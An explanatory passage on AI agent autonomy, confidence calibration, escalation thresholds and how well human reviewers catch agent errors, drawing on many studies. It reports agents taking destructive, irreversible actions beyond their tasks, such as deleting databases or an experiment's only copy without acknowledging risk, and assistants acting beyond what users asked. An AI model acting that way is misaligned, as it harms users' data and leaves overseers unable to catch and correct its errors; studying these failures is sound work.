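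Some newer models do better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models on 200 multiple-choice questions using the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. The two best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both scored 0.103, and the one human tester scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random with 25% stated confidence. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and the worst calibrated was a recent release, so an organisation can't infer good calibration from a model's accuracy or age.

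Agents' longer tasks are a harder test. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. A second agent running on the same model then inspected each solution and estimated the chance that it worked. The ranking score in the table is the chance that a randomly chosen working solution received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failed one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

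| Model | Tasks that succeeded | Average estimate | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 |

The sorting example has a ranking score of about 0.76, counting only the split between escalated and automatic items. With scores as low as those in the table, escalation would do little better than picking items at random. Telling the second agent to look for bugs reduced its overconfidence and raised Claude's ranking score to 0.64, though with only 100 tasks the improvement could be due to chance. In one case, a plausible one-line fix failed after the ordinary reviewer had given it an 85% chance of working. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that a later step would still drop the new field and gave the fix a 25% chance.

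An AI model's confidence scores can rank cases fairly well even when they are poorly calibrated. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to resolve 87 open mathematical conjectures. The model's stated chance of success averaged 62% and it resolved 10%, but its ranking score was 0.71. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found agents consistently overconfident. It recommends using their scores to rank cases and recalibrating the scores before treating them as probabilities.

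Recalibration means comparing past scores with actual results and adjusting the scores to fit. Kaddour and colleagues removed nearly all of GPT-5.2 Codex's calibration error this way. But the usual methods leave the order of the scores unchanged, so a confident mistake still ranks above correct answers with lower scores. In the sorting example, the same 1,000 items would go to the expert, and the same 120 errors would go unreviewed.

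*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) shows how much the choice of model can affect whether a confidence threshold catches errors. Sánchez, who works at the company Toryx, asked agents 41 questions about synthetic financial documents, three times each. With only the relevant documents to read, GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 answers and got 21 wrong, so a rule that sends answers below 90% confidence to a person would have sent none. Claude Fable 5 got 13 wrong, and the same rule would have sent 26 of its answers to a person, including eight of the errors.

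These counts come from an automated grader that Sánchez later found had rejected some correct answers, so the true error counts are probably lower. When the agents had to search a larger set of documents, models from six companies stated at least 80% confidence in 72% of their wrong answers, or about 50% under a provisional rescoring. A second company's model may not catch such mistakes either, because the six models tended to get the same questions wrong.

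An organisation can have people check a random sample of the automatically handled items to estimate how many high-confidence mistakes get through. In the sorting example, a sample of 500 would contain about seven of the 120 errors.

### Where to set the threshold

The best threshold depends on what an error costs compared with a review. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, work this out for a simple case. If the agent acts, the expected cost is its chance of being wrong multiplied by the cost of an error. If it escalates, the cost is the reviewer's time. Acting is cheaper only when

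chance of being right > 1 − (cost of a review ÷ cost of an error)

If an error costs four times as much as a review, the agent should act only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. If an error costs a hundred times as much, the threshold rises to 99%. These thresholds hold only if the agent's confidence is accurate and the person gets the escalated case right.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also measured the thresholds that models follow when nobody sets one. They asked eight models to predict recorded human decisions about loans, hotel bookings, comment moderation and film preferences. They told each model how accurate a prediction was likely to be, and the model then chose whether to act or escalate. They estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time, which was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, two models from the same family. An organisation that swapped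 one for the other could change how many cases reach a person without changing any setting. These aren't the strongest current models, so the exact figures are probably out of date.

Without the accuracy figure, the models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of the combinations of model and type of case. Instructions helped some models. GPT-5-mini chose the option with the smaller loss 65% of the time at first, and 87% of the time once it was given the relative loss from an error and more room to reason. Training a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to work through the losses made its choices almost perfect, even on a kind of decision that was not in its training. Without the accuracy figure, however, it used a made-up one, and its score fell to about 84%, because the training had not taught it to estimate its accuracy reliably.

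### How much autonomy people give agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examines how people supervise agents at work, using two kinds of data. Records from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, cover whole sessions, so they show when the agent stops and when its user steps in. Records from other companies' software that runs on Claude cover many more kinds of work, but only as separate tool calls.

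Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds and hardly changed, but the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. The growth was steady, with no jumps when new models came out, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. Users may have come to trust the agent more or given it more ambitious tasks.

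Users also supervised the agent differently as they gained experience. New users let it run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with about ten sessions. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching for trouble instead of approving each step, although they may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. Watching works fairly well for code, which people can test and revise before release, but an interruption can come too late to stop a payment.

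Escalation is common in practice. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as it did on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer the user a choice of approaches, which accounted for 35% of these stops. Only 11% were requests for approval. The study doesn't establish whether the agent stopped at the right moments.

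Anthropic had Claude rate 998,481 tool calls by the other companies' agents for risk and autonomy, each from 1 to 10, then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores. Most groups were low in risk, while autonomy varied widely. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, and trading cryptocurrency scored 2.2 and 7.7. Few groups scored high on both, and Anthropic suspects that many of the riskiest were security tests.

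The map can't show that anyone deliberately kept risky agents under closer supervision, though the pattern is consistent with people reserving autonomy for safe work. Risky calls were rare in any case, and nearly half of all calls came from software engineering. Unlike the five-level scale, the map's autonomy score measures whether the agent seems to follow explicit instructions or make its own decisions, so an agent that follows detailed instructions overnight without supervision could score low.

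A person appeared to be involved in 73% of the calls. Anthropic treats this figure as an upper bound because Claude sometimes detected a person who wasn't there. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls for the simplest goals to 67% for complex ones. Of all the calls, 0.8% appeared irreversible, but this figure depends on the definition, since Anthropic, unlike Safin and Balta, counts an email to a customer as irreversible.

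All of this comes from one provider, Anthropic, whose own model made the classifications. Anthropic checked the classifications against internal data where it could, but privacy rules kept its researchers from reading the underlying records. It also couldn't see whether a customer's staff reviewed an agent's work later.

Anthropic's newer study of Claude Code, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026), covers about 400,000 sessions from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the decisions in each session and classified them by who made them. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it, so autonomy differed between parts of the same task. The agent took about five actions per instruction from a novice and about twelve per instruction from an expert. The study leaves out sessions that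 ran without a user present, where autonomy is probably highest.

The February figures on approval predate a change to Claude Code, which then asked users to approve each action by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that, from 14 August, an automated check would replace these requests in new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the customer had chosen another default. The check blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent returns to asking for approval. Before the change, a quarter of interactive sessions already started in a mode that skips permission requests.

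On the five-level scale, the new default moves most actions from autonomy level 4 to level 5, and the system escalates to a person when the check keeps blocking the agent. Anthropic defends the change with tests in which the check stopped many more dangerous commands than people did, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Measuring an agent's autonomy

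Developers usually test agents with capability benchmarks, sets of tasks that the agent must complete alone. A benchmark score can indicate how much autonomy an agent could handle, but not how much it has, because a developer can place the same agent at any of the five levels. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The longest turns in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic points out that METR's figure is the time a person would need, while the other is the time the agent ran, but still concludes that people give agents less freedom than the models could handle.

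Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation" in which a user stands by to help. The evaluator chooses a pass mark, and the agent first attempts the tasks alone. If it passes, it is at autonomy level 5. If it fails, the user gives approvals and rejections, as at level 4. If it keeps failing, the user offers advice in later rounds and then shares the work. The agent's level is the highest one at which it passes.

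Under this procedure, a lack of skill can look like a lack of autonomy. An agent that always waits for approval will stall in the round without a user, so the test correctly places it below level 5. But an unskilled agent that never waits for approval may also fail that round, and the test would then give it a lower level even though its owner runs it unsupervised. A stricter pass mark could also lower an agent's level without any change in how people use it.

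The same paper suggests that an outside body could issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest autonomy level at which an agent may operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. The developer would submit the agent with evidence of how it behaves, and the body would run its own tests. Adding a tool, such as one that can change a database, could invalidate the certificate because the agent may then need approval in new situations.

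Another method is to read the agent's code without running it. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) tried this on ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source agent framework. In AutoGen, one setting determines whether an agent asks for human input after every step, only when it is about to finish, or never. Three researchers scored this setting along with the agent's possible actions, its environment, the limits on how long agents can interact, and how well a person can see what the agents are doing. In seven of the ten applications, the agents doing the work never consulted the user.

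Code inspection takes few resources and can't cause harm. It also examines the design directly, which suits a definition of autonomy as a design decision. But it can't show how people respond to an agent's requests, or what an agent does in an unexpected situation. Delegation also complicates inspection, because a person may talk to one agent while several others work unsupervised behind it. The three researchers agreed fairly well on human involvement, scoring 0.65 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but they scored only 0.30 on the actions an agent could take.

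Cihon and colleagues call the whole set of scores "autonomy", although actions and environment are aspects of agency. They report each score separately, so a reader can still distinguish agency from autonomy. They also found that most of the applications kept AutoGen's default oversight settings, so the people who choose a framework's defaults affect the autonomy of many agents that others build.

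## Why more autonomy leaves fewer errors corrected

A person can correct an agent's error only if they see it, recognise it as an error, and can act before it becomes final. Each step up the autonomy scale makes at least one of these conditions harder to meet, which is why Safin and Balta argue that an agent with more autonomy needs less agency.

At autonomy level 1, the person reads each result before asking for the next, so they notice most errors early. At level 2, the person no longer sees all of the agent's work as it happens. At level 3, they mainly see the agent's plan and questions, so an error the agent doesn't ask about can go unnoticed until the end.

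At level 4, the person sees the consequential action but not the work that led to it. A caseworker approving a finished case file may be reading a plausible summary of a document that the agent misread, and would have to open the document to find out. At level 5, no action waits for approval, so a supervisor who recognises an error may still be too late to stop it. Whether it can still be corrected depends on the agent's agency, because a reversible action leaves time for a correction. No observer could have stopped the nine-second deletion at PocketOS, but the 48-hour delay on Railway's website would have left time to reverse it.

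Checking how a task ended is a poor substitute for following the work. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 recorded runs in which agents wrote software, operated computers or analysed biological data. In 84% of the failed software and computer-use runs, the final step looked correct on its own.

### A simple model of the loss

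The following formula is this reference's own illustration, not a result from the literature:

expected loss = actions × error rate × (1 − catch rate) × cost per uncaught error

The catch rate is the share of the agent's errors that a reviewer stops before they take effect. Suppose an agent prepares 1,000 filings, 20 of them are wrong, and each error that gets through costs €500. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors lets four through, at a cost of €2,000. If the office then raises the agent's autonomy and the catch rate falls to 10%, 18 errors get through and cost €9,000. Both catch rates are illustrative assumptions.

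The office can bring the loss back to €2,000 without restoring the review. It can reduce the agent's agency, for instance by limiting the agent to filings that are cheap to amend, until an uncaught error costs about €111. Or it can use a model that gets about 0.44% of filings wrong. If the office changes only one of these figures, that figure must fall by a factor of 4.5, because 4.5 times as many errors now get through. The office can also combine the two, for example by halving the error rate and reducing the cost of an uncaught error to about €222.

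The drop in the catch rate adds €7,000 to the loss on 1,000 filings, so the more careful review saves money only if it costs less than €7 extra per filing, or ten minutes of staff time at €42 an hour. An office whose filings take half an hour to check would lose money on the review, which helps explain why organisations raise autonomy even when they expect more errors.

The formula also assumes that reviewers never make things worse, which Feng and colleagues doubt. If the reviewer who catches 80% of the errors also introduces errors into 1% of the 980 correct filings, that adds about ten errors to the four left uncaught, and the loss rises from €2,000 to about €6,900. The office would lose €10,000 with no review at all, so review still saves money, but only about €3,100 instead of €8,000.

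### Errors in a chain of steps

The filings in the example are separate, so a mistake in one doesn't affect the others. But within a single task, later steps usually depend on earlier ones. Mitchell and colleagues list cascading errors among the risks that arise when an agent carries out several steps on its own.

If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right and its errors are independent, it completes a 20-step task without error 82% of the time (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82). If a person catches and fixes four in five errors at each step, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the task succeeds 96% of the time. With that reviewer, the agent could work for about 100 steps, rather than 20, before its chance of success fell to 82%.

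Current models still show this effect. In *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026) built 105 command-line tasks, most of them with six segments, in which later segments depend on what earlier ones changed. Agents worked alone, and a run ended when the agent failed a segment. Claude Sonnet 5.5, the best of the six models tested, passed an average of 88% of the segments it reached, but only 47% of its runs completed all six. GLM-5.3-Flash, the weakest, passed 74% per segment and 16% overall. If a person had repaired four in five of Sonnet's failed segments, its pass rate per segment would have risen to about 98%, which compounds over six segments to an overall success rate of about 86%.

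These figures illustrate compounding but don't show whether errors are independent, because the 88% is a geometric mean, which by definition gives the overall figure when multiplied by itself six times.

Huang and colleagues also found that a task's length affects its difficulty less than how its steps depend on each other. They define a task's "depth" as the number of turns an agent must take in sequence because it needs one result to choose the next command. In two sets of tasks that people had written or reviewed, only tasks with both a lot of work and a lot of depth were harder than small ones. In four automatically generated sets, 94% of the tasks that a model solved needed at most three turns. An agent can therefore do well on apparently long tests and still struggle with a case file in which each decision depends on the last.

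### Curves of equal viability

Safin and Balta draw the trade-off on a chart with agency on one axis and autonomy on the other. Each curve joins deployments that are equally "viable", meaning equally preferable under the rules that apply. An organisation that raises autonomy has to give up some agency to stay on the same curve. The curves are a sketch and aren't based on a formula or measurements, so each designer has to decide how to measure viability.

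The loss formula can produce one such curve if the catch rate represents autonomy and the cost per error represents agency. In the table, the expected loss stays at €2,000 for 1,000 filings, 2% of which are wrong.

| Catch rate | Highest affordable cost per uncaught error |
|---|---|
| 95% | €2,000 |
| 80% | €500 |
| 60% | €250 |
| 40% | €167 |
| 20% | €125 |
| 10% | €111 |
| 0% | €100 |

The curve is much steeper where review is good. A fall in the catch rate from 95% to 80% reduces the tolerable loss by three quarters, while a fall from 20% to zero reduces it by only a fifth. If real deployments behave like this, an office with excellent reviewers gives up a lot by relaxing their work slightly, while an office whose reviewers approve nearly everything loses little by removing them. The second office may have wrongly believed that review was protecting it.

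Safin and Balta place four example configurations on their chart.

| Configuration | Position | Example | Their assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Low agency, low autonomy | A person supplies a document, the agent summarises it, and the person copies the summary into another system | Too much manual work for too little benefit |
| Supertool | High agency, low autonomy | A person triggers each step, and the agent updates a record or sends a formal notice | Highly viable, even under strict rules |
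| Autonomous monitor | Read-only agency, high autonomy | The agent scans new legislation and posts briefings to an internal dashboard | Viable, even under strict rules |
| Transformative agent | High agency, high autonomy | The agent runs a whole procurement process and writes to authoritative records at every step | The most valuable in theory and the hardest to deploy |

The baseline falls short because it is barely useful, although it is safe. The transformative agent would be very useful, but model errors and legal limits make it fall short too. "Viability" therefore combines usefulness with risk, and readers can't tell from a deployment's place on the chart whether low usefulness or high risk limits it.

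The supertool is also less safe than its low autonomy suggests, because a person can trigger an action without reviewing it. Suppose an official tells the agent to send a formal notice to a company, and the agent picks another company with a similar name. The notice goes out before the official sees the address. Low autonomy protects against this error only if the official sees the completed notice before it is final, which requires write staging or an approval step in addition to the initial command.

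The monitor can miss a new law, though it can't corrupt a record. Its supervisor reads the briefings, which don't mention the laws it missed, and so could catch almost none of these omissions. The configuration is therefore safe only if a missed law does little harm or somebody else is also watching for new laws.

### Five other factors

Two offices can choose the same agency and autonomy levels and get very different results. Safin and Balta name five factors that explain the difference, most of which affect a term in the loss formula.

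A stronger model makes fewer mistakes with its tools and copes better with ambiguous requests. Errors also depend on the agent's architecture, meaning how the software around the model handles memory, planning and the division of work. An agent without lasting memory can lose track of a long case however good its model is. The office often can't control how reliable its tools are, because it inherits its databases and registers. If a search tool returns an outdated statute, even a perfect model will apply the wrong law.

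An application passes through intake, checks, analysis, a decision and a notification, so improving an agent's speed at one step doesn't shorten the total time if the bottleneck is at another. Review can be that bottleneck. If an agent triples the number of drafts and the office keeps the same reviewer, each draft gets a third of the attention. The reviewer would then probably catch a smaller share of the errors, even though the agent has no more autonomy than before.

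The fifth factor, evaluation, is how an organisation finds out whether the configuration works. Safin and Balta point out that the designer has to build in ways to measure this, such as logs and human checks of samples, because without them nobody can assess the system afterwards. Confirming a low error rate also takes a lot of checking. In the filing example, the office would need to check about 670 filings and find no errors before it could be 95% confident that the error rate was below 0.44%.

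### How far better models loosen the coupling

A better model has a lower error rate, which in principle can make up for a lower catch rate. METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of progress on long tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model is likely to succeed half the time. METR also publishes an 80% horizon but not a 99% one, because measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

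The filing example starts at 98% reliability and needs more than 99.5% once the review weakens, and published horizons stop well short of that range. They also don't show how much reliability varies between tasks of similar length. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running on GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An organisation that could identify the first group in advance could safely give such an agent more autonomy on those tasks.

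Time horizons have grown exponentially since 2019, according to METR. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update found continued exponential growth in some abilities, but weaker performance on work that required judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

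The same proportional increase in an AI model's time horizon may be harder to achieve from some starting points than from others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking a person 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks taking two minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to extend its time horizon from three minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to five hours.

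Data from real work suggest that agents' failure rates fall proportionally less than their success rates rise. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success at least doubled in both groups, but the failure rate fell only from 77% to 54% and from 87% to 65%, respectively. Uncorrected errors depend on the failure rate, and both falls are much smaller than the factor of 4.5 in the filing example.

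That comparison is rough because research is harder than most filings, and many failures are obvious and harmless, as when an agent gives up. Success also varied with the kind of work. OpenAI puts the success rate at 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Monitoring is the closest of these tasks to the work of Safin and Balta's read-only monitor.

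In OpenAI's earlier data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. An organisation that removed the person because of such a success rate would lose corrections that had contributed to it.

The newest models also fall short in ordinary office work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that benchmarks exaggerate what agents can do at work. Its author, Naam, finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents could handle internally at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.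 METR itself cautions that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that agents do worse on messy ones.

Still, an agent can be reliable at one narrow job even if it falls short of a good employee overall. The public organisation that sorts its post with agents dropped its checkpoint once its classifier was accurate enough. Better models probably weaken the link between autonomy and uncorrected errors in this way, one task at a time, starting with routine work where the organisation has enough past cases to measure the error rate.

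Average accuracy can also improve faster than the qualities that make an agent safe to leave unsupervised. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) tested aspects of reliability such as whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. Reliability improved less than accuracy, and it barely improved on GAIA, one of the two benchmarks. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones. An inconsistent agent may pass a test before deployment and then fail on the same kind of case in use.

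### When errors cluster

Errors tend to follow other errors, so the 20-step calculation is wrong to treat them as independent. Rahman and colleagues had people label the steps in their software and computer-use runs as correct or incorrect. In software work, the next step was wrong 3% of the time after a correct step and 40% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the rates were 5% and 58%. The difference may partly arise because hard tasks produce more errors throughout, but Rahman and colleagues also traced many later mistakes to earlier ones.

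Clustering concentrates errors in fewer runs. With the software figures, about 4.8% of steps would be wrong in the long run. If errors at that rate were independent, 37% of 20-step runs would contain no errors. With clustering, about 54% would contain none, and the remaining runs would contain more errors each. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats independent errors as a useful starting assumption but finds that runs tend either to go well or to go badly wrong. It also finds that nobody can yet reliably predict which will happen.

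Agents seldom recover from their own mistakes. In Rahman and colleagues' data, agents solved the task in only 30.5% of runs after a first mistake, and in 38.5% they never noticed the mistake. When the mistake caused no visible failure, they noticed it on their own about one time in seven. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also found that agents rarely recover from an error, and that their accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of a long run to 44% in the last third.

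An early correction therefore helps more than the simple formula implies, because it also prevents the mistakes that would have followed. Reasoning and planning errors made up 46% of first mistakes in Rahman and colleagues' runs. If an organisation can have only one checkpoint, reviewing the agent's plan may prevent more errors than reviewing its finished work, although a check at the end is still the last chance to stop an irreversible action.

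Agents can sometimes correct errors without a person's help. Software agents overlooked 76% of their first mistakes but still solved the task in 72% of those runs, because failing tests and error messages exposed the problem. Computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of the tasks, because their environments provided less useful feedback. Automatic checks can therefore keep the share of errors caught high as people do less checking, provided that a program can distinguish correct results from incorrect ones. A filing with a valid format but the wrong amount would pass most such checks.

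A second AI model can also look for errors, but general-purpose models are poor at it. The best of the six that Rahman and colleagues tested found the first mistake in 27% of software runs and 32% of computer-use runs. Scout, a small model they trained for the purpose, did better. Using Scout to choose the best of several attempts raised success on one set of command-line tasks from 81.8% to 90.2%. This method works only when attempts have no outside effect until one is selected, so it suits an agent that writes to a staging area but not one that submits tax filings directly.

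### When rare errors dominate the loss

The loss formula still holds as a long-run average when errors are correlated, but that average can be misleading. Suppose the office's 2% error rate arises because the agent misreads a new rule in one of every 50 batches and gets all 1,000 filings in that batch wrong. At a catch rate of 10%, the average loss is still €9,000 per batch, but the office loses nothing in 49 batches and €450,000 in the other.

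The formula is wrong even on average when the errors reviewers miss differ in cost from those they catch. Suppose 19 of the 20 errors in a batch cost €100 each and the last costs €8,100, which again averages €500. If a reviewer catches 16 of the 20, the catch rate is 80% and the formula gives a loss of €2,000. The actual loss is €400 if the reviewer catches the €8,100 error and €8,400 if the reviewer misses it.

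*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their runs, mostly serious ones such as deleting files or databases. None was necessary for the task, and 75% were irreversible. In 97% of cases the agent did not acknowledge any risk, so a reviewer who relied on its account of the work would have had no warning. Some of these runs still counted as successes. In one, an agent that had run out of disk space deleted the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks, then completed its task.

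An organisation can partly solve this problem by applying the formula separately to each kind of action, with its own error rate, catch rate and cost, so that one dangerous deletion isn't averaged with a thousand harmless corrections. For the rarest errors, though, it will have too few cases to estimate any of these three values, and it is safer to limit the possible damage by restricting the agent's agency.

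Errors that share a cause are at least easier to find by sampling. After the agent submits 100 filings, the office could check five of them and release the other 900 only if all five are correct. If errors were scattered across 2% of filings, a sample of five would usually contain none. In the batch with the misread rule, all five would be wrong, and a checker who knew the new rule would catch them, limiting the loss to €50,000.

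## How well people catch agents' errors

The case for giving an agent less agency as it gains autonomy depends on human reviewers correcting a good share of its errors. The filing example used a rate of 80% without evidence. Researchers have mostly measured lower rates, some of them very low.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

Before Anthropic replaced permission prompts with an automated check as the default in Claude Code, it tested how well people respond to those prompts. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

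Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and did equally well regardless of session length.

The check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked only six that the check allowed. Those six were about 5% of the 116 commands the check missed, well below the testers' overall catch rate. Requiring both the check and a tester to approve each command would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to only 89.6%.

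Anthropic sells Claude Code and gains from longer uninterrupted sessions, so it had a commercial interest in this result. The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own code at risk, and a developer protecting a live database might read more carefully. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

Anthropic's data on real use suggest the same thing but are harder to interpret. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, but most prompts concern safe commands, so a careful reviewer would approve most of them too. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, which suggests they think harder about plans, although some may just prefer another approach.

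Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. A model rated how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users weren't assigned to these modes at random, so the two groups may have differed in their work or experience.

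### What a low catch rate does to the loss

In the filing example, 20 of 1,000 filings are wrong and each uncaught error costs €500, so the office loses €10,000 without review. Reviewers who catch 13.6% of the errors reduce the loss to €8,640. This saves €1.36 per filing, which pays for just under two minutes of staff time at €42 an hour. At a catch rate of 5%, the saving falls to €0.50 per filing.

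Reviewing a filing is a different task from approving a command, so an office shouldn't adopt 13.6% as its own figure. But lowering an agent from autonomy level 5 to level 4 on paper may correct very little.

Review can also do harm if the office relies on it when deciding what the agent may do. At a catch rate of 80%, the office can keep its loss to €2,000 as long as each uncaught error costs no more than €500. At 13.6%, that limit falls to about €116. An office that wrongly assumes 80% would therefore give the agent tools that can do more than four times as much damage per error as the office can afford.

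### Errors that look like correct work

The commands in Anthropic's experiment were clearly dangerous, but an agent's mistake often looks like good work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of each person's tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't detect. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that passing these tests didn't guarantee correct code.

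Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5. The table shows how far their checking got.

| Stage of review | Tasks that reached it, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Some check beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| A check of a risk relevant to the task | 40 |
| Evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
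| The participant recognised the defect | 30 |
| The participant fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted test. Few skipped checking altogether. The largest drop came because many checks could not have revealed the defect. In one task, the agent's code for adding up a member's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example didn't necessarily expose this, but a test with a charge and an equal refund did, because the balance should have been zero. An auditor who saw only that the reviewer had run extra tests could easily conclude that the review was sound.

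Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents had no measurable effect. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, though part of the extra time must have gone on the repair itself.

Vigilance may also fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the agent's code had visibly failed in the previous task, but only one of 11 when the agent had completed a task correctly since the visible failure. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the pattern as suggestive. If it holds, it is a problem for an office whose agent gets 98% of filings right, because most errors there will follow a long run of correct work.

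People catch more of an agent's errors in some conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to allow or deny every action blocked 59.6% of these seven.

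The 34 people in this group saw only 18 prompts, written in plain language, and should have refused more than a third of them. That made the task much easier than spotting one bad command in a long session. Some of their approvals may not have been mistakes. For example, 30 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome even if they hadn't asked for it.

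### Automation bias

People tend to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, which psychologists call automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and notes that the bias appears to vary in strength with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

Expertise reduces the bias but does not remove it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and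 46%.

People can still miss an AI's errors after training. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases, with the option of consulting ChatGPT. Physicians given a version with deliberately flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those given a version with sound advice. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it can't show whether the course helped.

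The design of the review process also affects how many errors people catch. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error accepted more wrong figures. Paying a bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. A person's attitude to AI was the best predictor of performance, with sceptics catching more errors than enthusiasts. An office would probably catch fewer errors if it let staff approve a case with one click but required a written justification for every rejection.

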